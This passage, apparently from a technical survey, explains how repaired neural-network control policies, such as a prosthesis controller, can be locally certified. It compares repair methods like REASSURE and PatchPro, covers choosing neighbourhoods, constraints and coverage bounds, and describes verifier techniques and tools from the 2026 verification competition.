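A large γ protects the neighbouring regions but makes the fade-out steep. With γ = 10 in the example, the patched policy outputs 2.9 at (2.9, 2.9) and 5.9 at (2.9, 3.0), just across the border. The policy is continuous, as Fu and Li require, but a motor might respond to such a steep slope much as it would to a jump. Majd and colleagues later compared REASSURE with their own repair method, NNRepLayer, on the prosthesis.

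The patches also enlarge the network. On the collision avoidance network, which originally had about 3,000 parameters, each region added 66 on average. Decoupling doubles the number of parameters once, however many regions it repairs. REASSURE adds that many after about 45 regions, and 87 regions add roughly 5,700. To limit this growth, Fu and Li suggest removing redundant inequalities, which they had already done to get the figure of 66, or starting the patch at a later layer, which usually has fewer units than the network has inputs.

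They tried the second option, starting the patch at a later layer, on an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. Repairs on 50 images lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while the decoupled method lowered it to 68.9%. But such a patch is local only in terms of that later layer's values. Two inputs that are far apart can produce similar values there, so the guarantee that distant inputs keep their old outputs no longer applies.

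The most serious limitation for local certificates is that a linear region can be very small. In another experiment, Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier with 784 inputs on 100 images that it had misclassified in its own test set of 10,000. Accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, which those 100 images alone would account for, so the patches seem to have corrected hardly any others. If the linear region around an operating input is smaller than the neighbourhood the developer wants to certify, the developer has to patch every faulty region that the neighbourhood touches, and finding all of them once again takes a lot of computation.

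### Patches for whole neighbourhoods

PatchPro, the method of Chi and colleagues, repairs a network in the neighbourhoods of chosen samples, each consisting of the inputs within a radius r of one sample. Each neighbourhood gets its own patch, a small network whose output is added to that of the original. An indicator outside the network checks whether an input lies in one of these neighbourhoods and, if it does, switches on the corresponding patch.

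The patches are trained to minimise a bound computed by the verifier DeepPoly, which encloses the output of each unit between two linear functions. Chi and colleagues work with classifiers, so they bound the score of each wrong label minus the score of the right one. DeepPoly produces a linear function of the input that is at least as large as this difference throughout the neighbourhood, and its maximum over a box is easy to calculate. The training loss is the sum of the positive maxima, so a loss of zero proves that no input in the neighbourhood can receive a wrong label. For a policy with the constraint y ≤ 3, the loss would be the amount by which the upper bound on y exceeds 3.

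DeepPoly's bounds can be too loose for the loss to reach zero even when the patch is good enough. PatchPro then halves the neighbourhood along the input that contributes most to the loss and trains on the smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. If the loss is still above zero after a set number of rounds, it returns the network without a guarantee. Chi and colleagues report provable repairs in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets. They also place patches at later layers to handle larger networks. The guarantee covers a full neighbourhood, as a local certificate requires, rather than the two-dimensional slices of the 2021 work.

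When an input lies outside every certified neighbourhood, PatchPro uses a heuristic to choose one or more existing patches and adds them anyway. This is meant to help image classifiers, where a patch that protects one image may also protect others. In a policy, it would change commands at inputs where nothing was wrong, and no proof covers the changed commands. Leaving all patches off outside the certified neighbourhoods would be more cautious, but the output could then jump at the edge of each neighbourhood, because the indicator can only turn a patch fully on or off.

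Overlapping neighbourhoods are another difficulty for control. PatchPro trains the patches one at a time but adds both to the output where two boxes overlap, so a proof about one patch does not cover their sum. This hardly matters for a few unrelated images, but operating inputs recorded a fraction of a second apart will often have overlapping neighbourhoods. The developer could use one patch for each overlapping group, or verify the overlaps separately if the verifier can handle the indicator.

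### Two-level lattice controllers

The methods above need a constraint on the policy's output. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, work with the closed loop directly, on the assumption that the developer has a model of the controlled system in the form xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)u, where u is the policy's output. They also require a special type of ReLU network, the two-level lattice:

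u(x) = the maximum over all groups of (the minimum of ℓᵢ(x) within the group), where ℓᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.

Each flat piece of such a policy is one of the functions ℓᵢ, and its slope and offset are weights in the first layer. The developer can therefore see which weights determine the command at a given state. In an ordinary network, a single weight usually affects many pieces.

The repair begins with a set of starting states from which the system avoids the unsafe states for T steps, and one counterexample (a state that leads to an unsafe one). It then solves two convex optimisation problems, which solvers can handle efficiently.

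The local problem finds the smallest change to ℓᵢ, the function active at the counterexample, that makes the next state safe. After this change, the minimum and maximum may no longer select ℓᵢ there. The global problem therefore holds the repaired ℓᵢ fixed and changes the other functions as little as possible so that ℓᵢ is selected again. For this, ℓᵢ must be the smallest function in its own group at the counterexample, and every other group must contain at least one function that is no larger than ℓᵢ there.

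Either change could make a safe starting state unsafe, so both problems include limits on the size of the weights. These limits ensure that within T steps the system moves no further from its starting state than

β(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ),

where β bounds the length of the first step and L bounds the factor by which each step can exceed the one before. As long as this distance does not exceed the gap between the safe starting states and the unsafe states, the system cannot reach an unsafe state in time. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, so the algorithm may fail to find a repair that exists.

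Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated car that moves at a constant 0.3 metres per second and whose policy controls only the steering. They corrupted some of the training data so that the car would steer into a forbidden area, then repaired one counterexample close to the area's edge. Solving both problems took about 8.4 seconds, and the repaired car stayed out of the area in a 50-step simulation.

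However, the example is a weak test of the safety bound. The safe starting states are 3.25 metres from the forbidden area, and the guarantee covers seven 0.01-second steps. The car travels 2.1 centimetres in that time, so it could not reach the area under any policy. The calculated bound on this movement is about 3.25 metres, because the algorithm sets L so that the bound equals the distance to the forbidden area. A bound this loose would probably rule out many good repairs if the safe states were closer to that area.

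The method's proof covers only the counterexample and the starting states that were already safe, not a neighbourhood of the counterexample. A developer who wants a local certificate around the repaired state still has to run a verifier on the closed loop.

| Method | Region guaranteed | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled networks | Chosen polytopes, in practice lines and two-dimensional slices | Possible at distant inputs; the output can jump |
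| APRNN | Chosen polytopes with a manageable number of corners | Possible at distant inputs; no jumps in a ReLU network |
| REASSURE | Each linear region that receives a patch | None beyond a thin strip, where the output can change steeply; patches at later layers lose this guarantee |
| PatchPro | Neighbourhoods of chosen samples, if training succeeds and they do not overlap | Patches chosen by a heuristic, without proof; the output can jump |
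| Two-level lattice repair | One counterexample state, and the safe starting states for T steps | Possible at any other state, within limits on the weights |

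## Choosing the inputs, the neighbourhoods and the constraints to verify

After any of these repairs, the developer must choose which inputs to centre the neighbourhoods on, how to measure distance from them, how large to make ε, and which constraints to verify. Poor choices leave the proof valid, but it may cover few of the inputs that the policy will receive.

### Which inputs to use as centres

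The samples from the repair are the obvious centres, but there are few of them. The prosthesis policy had 150, while ten minutes of walking at 100 readings a second produces 60,000 decisions. Old recordings can also be misleading. Majd and colleagues recorded their training data from a healthy person walking without a prosthesis. When the same person later walked on the device, its weight and off-axis position made the strides slower and asymmetrical, unlike those in the training data. A repair also changes the policy's commands, and therefore the states the machine reaches. The best centres therefore come from tests of the repaired policy on the actual machine, or from simulation where such tests would be dangerous.

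Developers should include inputs from runs that went badly. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, used the verifier Marabou on a policy that parks a simulated car. At the three inputs they chose, a collision was possible, but the policy gave none of six kinds of dangerous command. However, all three came from successful episodes. The policy fails to park in about 4% of attempts, and inputs from just before those failures would have been a harder test.

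The parking study also shows that a check without neighbourhoods leaves out the effect of sensor noise. Bellotti and colleagues added random noise to the distance readings and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one test, 11% of the noisy inputs led to a dangerous command. Such runs cannot replace the verification of input ranges, which they leave to future work.

### Distance and ε in physical units

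A useful ε starts from what the sensors can do. Suppose a thigh sensor is accurate to within 0.5 degrees and its strap can slip by up to 2 degrees between adjustments. A recorded reading may already be 0.5 degrees too low. When the leg returns to the same position later, the new reading may be 0.5 degrees too high, and the strap can add another 2. The neighbourhood therefore needs

ε = 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3 degrees,

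or in general ε = 2e + d, where e is the sensor error and d the expected drift. If the centre comes from a noise-free simulation, e + d is enough. *System-level Safety Guard* (2023) describes a similar calculation for a controller in operation: from a measurement and its error bounds, it derives a set that is guaranteed to contain the true state.

Each input needs its own ε. If the sensor also measures angular velocity to within 3 degrees per second, without drift, the same formula gives 6 degrees per second. Developers often rescale all inputs to run from 0 to 1. With a range of 60 degrees for the angle and 600 degrees per second for the velocity, the two allowances become 0.05 and 0.01. Using 0.05 for both would let the velocity vary five times as much as necessary, and the verifier might find a violation that no real reading can cause. Using 0.01 for both would let the angle vary by only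 0.6 degrees, less than the strap can slip. The condition |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, with a separate εᵢ for each input, still describes a box, so verifiers can handle it just as easily.

The allowance can also differ by direction. Grese and Pasareanu describe tests that change one input by different amounts upwards and downwards, which would suit a strap that only slips down. Tests can also change a few inputs by a lot. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark on estimating the remaining life of aircraft components, in which between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. This is closer to a few faulty sensors than to slight noise in all of them.

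Sensor drift grows with time, so a certificate with a larger d lasts longer but is harder to prove. Alternatively, one can use a small d and verify again once the sensors have drifted. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* verifies at every time step and checks only the current input set, because a single check in advance would have to cover every set that might occur.

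### Histories that cannot happen

The prosthesis policy's input consists of ten readings of each of four signals. A box around this input lets all 40 numbers vary independently, although they describe one continuous movement. With ε = 3 degrees, the box includes histories in which one angle reading is 3 degrees above its recorded value and the next, a hundredth of a second later, is 3 degrees below. To produce those readings, the leg's angular velocity would have to differ from the recorded movement by 600 degrees per second, but the box allows the velocity readings to differ by at most 6 degrees per second.

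Linear constraints on the input set can exclude these histories. Strap slip shifts all ten angle readings by the same amount, so only sensor error can make neighbouring readings deviate differently from their recorded values. If aₖ is the deviation of the k-th reading, then

|aₖ₊₁ − aₖ| ≤ 4e = 2 degrees.

The nine constraints of this kind for one angle signal leave at most (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%, of the original box. The constraints for the thigh and shin angles together leave less than 0.07%. The developer can add constraints that tie each change in angle to the measured velocity, since the angle should change between readings by about 0.01 times the velocity.

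Some verifiers accept such constraints directly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes an algorithm that takes linear constraints one at a time and uses each to shrink the current box. If any input's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the box is empty and can be discarded. The constraints on neighbouring readings shrink the box only after the verifier has split it, because at first every reading can take any value between −3 and 3. Once a split restricts a₁ to between 2 and 3, a₂ must be at least 0, so the algorithm removes any part of the box where a₂ is negative.

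If the verifier accepts only boxes, the developer can add a linear layer in front of the policy. The layer takes one drift value between −2 and 2 degrees and ten noise values between −1 and 1, and adds them to the recorded readings. Every point in the box of these inputs corresponds to a history whose readings share the same drift.

A proof for the plain box is still valid because the box contains every possible history as well as the impossible ones. Constraints that are too tight are more dangerous, because a loose sensor or lost data can produce the jumps they exclude. It is therefore sensible to try the plain box first and add constraints only if the verifier returns an impossible counterexample.

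Successive windows overlap too. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) describes this for Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. At each step, Aurora's window drops the oldest entry for each of its three signals and adds a new one. The prosthesis policy likewise keeps 36 of its 40 input numbers from one decision to the next. A proof about consecutive decisions has to respect this overlap, or the same reading could have different values in different windows. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduces whiRL 2.0, a tool for such proofs that builds the overlap into its rules for moving from one state to the next.

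Shortening the window of past readings reduces the number of inputs. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) uses a version of Aurora with three past readings per signal instead of ten, so it has 9 inputs instead of 30. Earlier work had found that a policy with only two readings performed about as well as one with ten. But changing the window means training a new policy, so this option is more useful before a repair than after one.

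### Grouping inputs into regions

Even at one second per neighbourhood, verifying all 60,000 inputs from a ten-minute walk would take almost 17 hours. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of checks by verifying regions around groups of similar inputs. It divides the labelled data into clusters and splits them until each contains only one label. Each region is a ball around a cluster's centre. Its radius is the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the centre rather than the largest, because the correct label is less certain near the edge.

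For one ACAS Xu network, the algorithm sorted about 2.7 million inputs into 7,100 clusters of two or more. Gopinath and colleagues ran the verifier Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 18 completely safe, found counterexamples in 6, and ran out of time on some or all of the labels in 12 others. For a policy with a numerical output, the developer could group inputs by which side of an if-then constraint they are on, so that the outputs in each region are either all at most 1 or all at least 3.

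The proofs cover only part of each cluster, because they leave out inputs further than the average distance from the centre. Reluplex also could not handle the Euclidean distance that had defined the clusters, so Gopinath and colleagues used the sum of the differences in all coordinates instead, with the same radius. In five dimensions, this region fills only about 5% of the Euclidean ball of that radius. The method did poorly on images with 784 inputs, where all ten clusters they checked contained counterexamples.

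### Counterexamples that an expert would reject

The developers of the ACAS Xu networks did not accept every counterexample from this experiment. They expected a valid one to have the same heading angle and two aircraft speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore searched again with these three values fixed, first at those of the cluster's centre and then at the most common values in the cluster. In two of the six clusters, the verifier found no counterexample in either search. The developers confirmed the counterexamples in the other four but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

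For image classifiers, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. A counterexample is a false positive if an expert would accept the new label, for instance because a slightly altered 0 now also looks like a 6. On one digit classifier, the verifier α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples. A panel of nine other networks, standing in for the expert, classed 48 of them as false positives. A manual check found that the panel had made mistakes in both directions, and correcting them raises the total to 79, or about 11%. When the researchers restricted the verifier's search to labels that the panel had not accepted for the original image, 22 of 682 counterexamples were false positives.

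Experts have less room to dispute a counterexample to an output constraint. An output of 3.2 breaks a limit of 3 whatever an expert thinks, so the only reason to reject the counterexample is that its input cannot occur. Rejecting it by hand proves nothing about the rest of the neighbourhood, so the developer has to express that reason as a constraint on the inputs and run the verifier again.

### Which constraints to check

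Hand-written constraints can have gaps. In one parking scene with another vehicle behind the car, Bellotti and colleagues checked that the policy would not reverse with the throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, or at 0.75 and above, but neither check covers reversing at 0.6.

Examples can help when a rule is hard to write down. Carmel and Katz ask an expert to label pairs of inputs and actions as desirable or undesirable, then train a decision tree to tell them apart. They use the tree to retrain the policy, but each path through it is a list of simple conditions, most of which a developer could also give to a verifier. Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a method that collects constraints automatically during training by drawing a small box around each unsafe state and merging constraints that are similar enough. Both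 methods depend on failures that have already occurred.

The list must also include constraints that the policy met before the repair. Suppose the two-input policy, y = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(x₁ − x₂) + b, must satisfy y ≥ −1 as well as y ≤ 3. With b = 0, it satisfies y ≥ −1 everywhere, because neither R term can be negative. But the repair that lowers b to −1.8 changes the output at (0.2, 0) from 0.4 to −1.4. That input is newly broken, because it met both constraints before the repair and now violates y ≥ −1.

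Checks near (2, 0) miss this completely. The nearest violation of the lower limit is 1.6 away, while the certified radius is 0.4. Yet the damage is larger than the benefit:

| Share of the domain | b = 0 | b = −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Output above 3 | 31% | 11% |
| Output below −1 | 0% | 38% |
| Both constraints hold | 69% | 51% |

No other change to the bias solves the problem. A positive certified radius at (2, 0) requires b to be below −1, but the output equals b wherever both ReLUs are off, so it would be below −1 across a quarter of the domain. Multiplying both output weights by 0.55 avoids this because the output can then never be negative.

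Formerly safe inputs therefore need checking after every repair, unless the policy is proven not to have changed at those inputs, as REASSURE proves for inputs away from its patches. Running the old and new policies on all logged inputs takes little time and reveals every one that the repair has broken. The developer can then verify neighbourhoods around the inputs that are still safe, starting with those whose outputs have moved closest to a limit. In the prosthesis experiments, Majd and colleagues' repairs broke between 0.09% and 0.19% of test inputs on average, depending on the constraint. The higher rate would mean about 110 newly unsafe commands in ten minutes of walking.

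### Measuring coverage

The share of the domain that a certificate covers is a useful measure when a policy has two inputs, but not when it has 40. With 40 inputs, a box that spans a fifth of the domain's width in every direction fills 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, of the domain's volume. Billions of such boxes would cover almost none of the domain, though they might contain nearly every input that a walking person produces. The developer therefore has to measure coverage by recording new operating inputs and counting how many lie inside a certified neighbourhood.

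Suppose that all n new inputs do. If the true miss rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives it a 5% chance is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 2,000, p is about 0.15%, which at 100 decisions per second allows about 90 uncovered decisions in ten minutes. Reducing the bound to one uncovered decision in ten minutes would take about 180,000 independent inputs. If 10 of the 2,000 inputs had been uncovered, the bound would be about 0.85%. The certificate does not apply to an uncovered input, which may still be safe, so the machine needs some other safeguard for it.

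The new inputs must not have been used to choose the centres or ε. A developer who enlarges the neighbourhoods until all 2,000 inputs fit has used those inputs to choose ε and needs another set. A random split of one recording is not good enough either, because almost every test window has a near-copy among the centres, recorded a hundredth of a second earlier or later.

Correlation between readings weakens the bound in the same way. At 100 readings per second, 2,000 consecutive windows last 20 seconds. If a stride takes about a second, the developer has observed only about 20 strides, all from one person on one surface. With strides as the independent units, the formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of strides that leave the certified neighbourhoods. Uncovered decisions are also likely to cluster. Ninety of them spread over ten minutes might do little harm, but ninety in a row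 last 0.9 seconds, about as long as a stumble. A better sample would take a few windows from each of many walks, with different speeds, surfaces and wearers.

Coverage also depends on how many neighbourhoods the verifier proves. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports a related measure, the percentage of 100 consecutive time steps at which a network is provably robust to a given level of noise. Its networks process recent sensor readings, and one of them estimates the charge of a battery. More noise makes robustness harder to prove. Similarly, with a larger ε the verifier can prove fewer neighbourhoods, but each one it proves contains more inputs, so coverage can rise or fall.

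### Mapping the safe part of the domain

Another approach is to search the domain for all its safe regions, then check which operating inputs lie in them. An exact method uses a verifier to check a box. If the box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the method splits it in half and checks each half the same way, until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In the two-input example, part of the border between safe and unsafe inputs is diagonal, so no finite set of boxes fits it exactly and the method needs a minimum box size to stop.

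Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that the exact problem is #P-hard, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that solves it quickly for every network. Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with sampling. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box. If all the inputs meet the constraint, it reports the box as safe, and if all violate it, as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the procedure, with ε as the smallest side length of a box.

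The guarantee follows from the same formula as the coverage bound. If all n samples are safe, then with confidence α at least a fraction R of the box is safe, where 1 − Rⁿ = α. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method with two samples, which at 95% confidence would guarantee the safety of only 22% of the box. With 2,000 samples, this rises to 99.85%. Methods that enclose all possible outputs avoid this uncertainty but need more computation.

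A box that ε-ProVe reports as safe can therefore contain violations, so the report is not a local certificate. It is more useful as a list of candidates for a sound verifier, particularly for policies with few inputs. With 40 inputs, a guarantee for 99.85% of a box's volume may be useless, because the inputs the policy receives in practice could all lie in the remaining 0.15%.

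## How verifiers decide a local question, and which tools to use

A verifier decides a local question by bounding the policy's output over the neighbourhood, by searching the neighbourhood for a violation, or by a mixture of the two. The two-input policy with b = −1.8,

y = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(x₁ − x₂) − 1.8,

is small enough to follow through each method. Its largest output within ε of (2, 0) is 2.2 + 2ε. At ε = 0.3 the true maximum is therefore 2.8, and the limit y ≤ 3 holds. A verifier has to reach that conclusion without the formula.

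### Bounding the output

Interval bounds require the least computation. The verifier replaces each input with an interval and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. For the highest value of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, it uses the upper end of xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and the lower end where wᵢ is negative. Within 0.3 of (2, 0), x₁ lies between 1.7 and 2.3, and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3, so both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 1.4 and 2.6. The upper bound on the output is therefore 2.6 + 2.6 − 1.8 = 3.4, which is too high to prove the limit. For a general ε the bound is 2.2 + 4ε, so intervals prove the limit only up to ε = 0.2, half the true radius.

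The error comes from treating the two units as independent. The first reaches 2.6 only when x₂ is 0.3, and the second only when x₂ is −0.3. Interval bounds are sound, because the true output always lies inside them, but they are incomplete. Computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice, and they tend to get looser with every layer.

Linear bounds, such as those DeepPoly computes for PatchPro, preserve how units depend on shared inputs. They enclose each unit between two linear functions of the inputs, and a ReLU that stays on throughout the neighbourhood leaves these functions unchanged. Both ReLUs stay on within 0.3 of (2, 0), so the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1.8 = 2x₁ − 1.8. The x₂ terms cancel, so the verifier finds the exact maximum of 2.8 at once.

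An unstable ReLU, one whose input z can be negative or positive within the region, causes more trouble because no single linear function matches it. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the verifier can use

αz ≤ R(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper function is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the bound it gives can be loose. For example, halving both output weights, the repair that meets the limit on the whole domain, gives the policy y = ½R(x₁ + x₂) + ½R(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between −3 and 3, the input z to each ReLU ranges from −6 to 6, so R(z) ≤ z/2 + 3. Substituting this into both terms gives y ≤ x₁/2 + 3, which is at most 4.5. The true maximum is 3, and interval bounds give 6.

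Linear bounds are also sound and incomplete. The computation they require grows quickly with network depth, because the verifier works back to the inputs once for every layer whose bounds it needs. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to the slope of the lower function, which the tool adjusts to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Results from the 2026 competition suggest how many questions such bounds can settle on their own. One entry, SuperSimple, follows the gradient of the output to search for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and never splits the problem into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. So a simple search finds most of the violations that the best tool finds, but most of the proofs need case splitting. The gap in proofs would probably be smaller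 on an ordinary set of questions, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed questions that basic linear bounds can settle.

### Splitting the question into cases

Branch and bound cuts a question into parts when the first bound is too loose, bounds each part, and cuts again wherever a part remains undecided. In the example, cutting x₂ into two strips lowers the interval bound at ε = 0.3 from 3.4 to 3.1. With four strips, each 0.15 wide, it is

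2 × 2.3 + 0.15 − 1.8 = 2.95

in every strip, which proves the limit.

With k strips the bound is 2.2 + 2ε + 2ε/k, so the number of strips needed grows as ε approaches the certified radius. Three strips are just enough at ε = 0.3, but ε = 0.39 requires 39. At ε = 0.4 the limit still holds, but no finite number of strips can prove it. Cutting x₁ as well would not help, because the part with the largest x₁ would keep the same bound.

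Splitting on the state of a ReLU avoids this. For the policy with halved weights, where linear bounds gave 4.5 on the whole domain, the verifier can first consider the inputs at which the first ReLU is off. For these inputs, y = ½R(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 3, so this case needs no further splitting. When the first ReLU is on, the verifier splits on the second. If both are on, y = x₁, and if only the first is on, y = ½(x₁ + x₂). Neither exceeds 3, so the proof is complete after three cases.

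Branch and bound is sound if its bounds are sound. For a ReLU network, it is also complete if it splits on ReLU states and solves each fully split case exactly, because there are only finitely many combinations of states. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including the condition that defines a case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, in that case's linear bounds. Splitting on inputs often works well when the network has few inputs. PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks.

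The amount of computation a verifier needs depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions let only a single pixel change. It settled 38 of 60 questions about much smaller classifiers, which were chosen partly for their difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more of them. In Ladner and colleagues' results, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 ReluSplitter questions, while NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, solved 57.

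Better heuristics are unlikely to remove the worst case. Another benchmark in the competition turns 3-SAT formulas, a standard hard logic puzzle, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input ranges from 0 to 1 and represents a true-or-false variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and a second is used to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A fast and complete verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

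### Mixed-integer encoding

A developer can also hand the whole question to a general optimisation solver. The only difficulty is to write h = R(z) with linear inequalities. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 does it:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ uδ

h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. When δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. Stable ReLUs need no δ, because h is either always z or always 0. Within 0.3 of (2, 0), the encoding has no δ variables, so the question is an ordinary linear program.

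The solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the last two inequalities gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same straight line as before, so the first bound for the policy with halved weights is again 4.5. The solver improves this bound by fixing one δ after another. The first bound depends heavily on l and u. Replacing −6 and 6 with −100 and 100 leaves the encoding correct but raises the first bound to 51.5. For this reason, α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, first computes tight bounds for the intermediate layers.

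In exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete, but its running time can double with every unstable ReLU. It is especially useful for local certificates because it can find the certified radius directly, without binary search. The developer computes l and u over a fixed, larger box, then uses the solver to find the smallest ε at which some input violates the limit. In the example, the solver returns 0.4. If it runs out of time, it still reports a lower bound on the true radius, and the developer can certify any ε below that bound.

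### SMT-based search

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search through true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex and its successor Marabou apply this to neural networks by first solving only the linear part of the question, treating z and h as separate variables. For example, when checking whether the output y of the policy with halved weights can exceed 3, such a solver might propose x = (0, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 4. This gives y = 4, but both ReLUs actually output 0 at that point. The solver then adjusts the variables of any ReLU where h doesn't match the output for z, and splits on a ReLU only if the adjustments keep failing.

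NeuralSAT adds another technique from logic solvers, learning from contradictions. Suppose x₁ is positive throughout the region. If both ReLUs were off, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both be at most 0, so their sum, 2x₁, would also be at most 0, a contradiction. The solver records that at least one of the two must be on. In a network with 96 unstable ReLUs, this one rule excludes a quarter of all on/off combinations.

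SMT-based search is sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. Its running time depends on how many splits it needs and how many cases each learned rule removes.

### Exact set propagation

The last method computes all the outputs that a neighbourhood can produce. NNV and nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University, do this with star sets. A star set has a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one can move along them. A layer's weights transform the centre and the directions exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the set splits in two, one part for each state, and each part gains a constraint.

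The region within 0.3 of (2, 0) does not split, and the method returns every output from 1.6 to 2.8. On the whole domain, it produces four pieces, one for each triangle on which the policy is linear. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pieces that actually occur, which each unstable ReLU can double. To limit that number, both tools start with approximate sets, which are sound but incomplete, and switch to exact sets when necessary.

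When the constraint fails, a verifier that computes exact sets can find every input that violates it. With b = −1.8 and ε = 0.5, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples, the strip with x₁ between 2.4 and 2.5. Other methods might return only the counterexample (2.5, 0), which is much less informative to a developer planning another repair.

### Writing the question down

With most tools, the developer describes the violation, and the tool searches for an input that satisfies the description. "Unsat" means that no such input exists and the constraint is proved, while "sat" comes with a counterexample. Bellotti and colleagues wrote their parking questions for Marabou this way, as ranges of dangerous commands. If the constraint is y ≤ 3, the developer has to enter y > 3, because entering y ≤ 3 will return "sat" for almost any policy.

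Negating a constraint swaps "and" and "or". The prosthesis rule y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3 becomes one simple query for an output strictly between 1 and 3 with the thigh angle in its band. The range −14 ≤ y ≤ 24 becomes two alternatives, y < −14 or y > 24. A tool that can't express strict inequalities would have to search 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 for the prosthesis rule. With b = −1, the policy outputs exactly 3 at (2, 0), so the tool would wrongly return the repaired sample as a counterexample. One of the 2026 entries, Agate, could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

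The competition uses the ONNX file format for networks and VNN-LIB for questions. The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to write a limit that depends on the input, such as |y − y′| ≤ 2. LinearizeNN, a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, works around this by adding a connection that carries the inputs past the network and a layer that combines them with the output. For the prosthesis, the extra layer would compute y − y′, and the limits would be fixed at −2 and 2.

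A second version of the format, released in 2026, allows linear arithmetic in the constraints and more than one network in a question. It would let a developer state directly that neighbouring sensor readings cannot differ sharply, or ask whether the repaired policy ever differs from the old one by more than a given amount. Tool support is still patchy. On each of the four benchmarks that existed only in the new format, at most five tools solved any problems.

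### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Main method | Networks | Input sets | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound; mixed-integer programming for small networks | Most common layers, including recurrent and transformer layers, with ReLU or smooth activations | Boxes and unions of boxes | 1st |
| NNV | Star sets, first approximate, then exact | Feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks | Polytopes | 5th |
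| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones; some residual connections | Polytopes | 11th |
| Marabou | SMT-based search with linear programming | Several activation functions and layouts | Linear constraints | Did not enter |
| MIPVerify | Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise-linear networks | Boxes and linear constraints | Did not enter |
| Veritex | Exact sets, combined with repair | ReLU networks | Polytopes | Did not enter |

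Teams were working on the first three tools in 2026. NNV, now in its third major version, requires a MATLAB licence, but its developers have begun a Python successor, n2v, that needs no commercial software. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, while nnenum can use a free one. MIPVerify, Marabou and Veritex were absent from the competition, so there is no current, independent measure of their speed and errors, though developers may still maintain them.

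The field is changing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and the 2026 competition had eleven. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved nearly as many questions as the winner and received no penalties.

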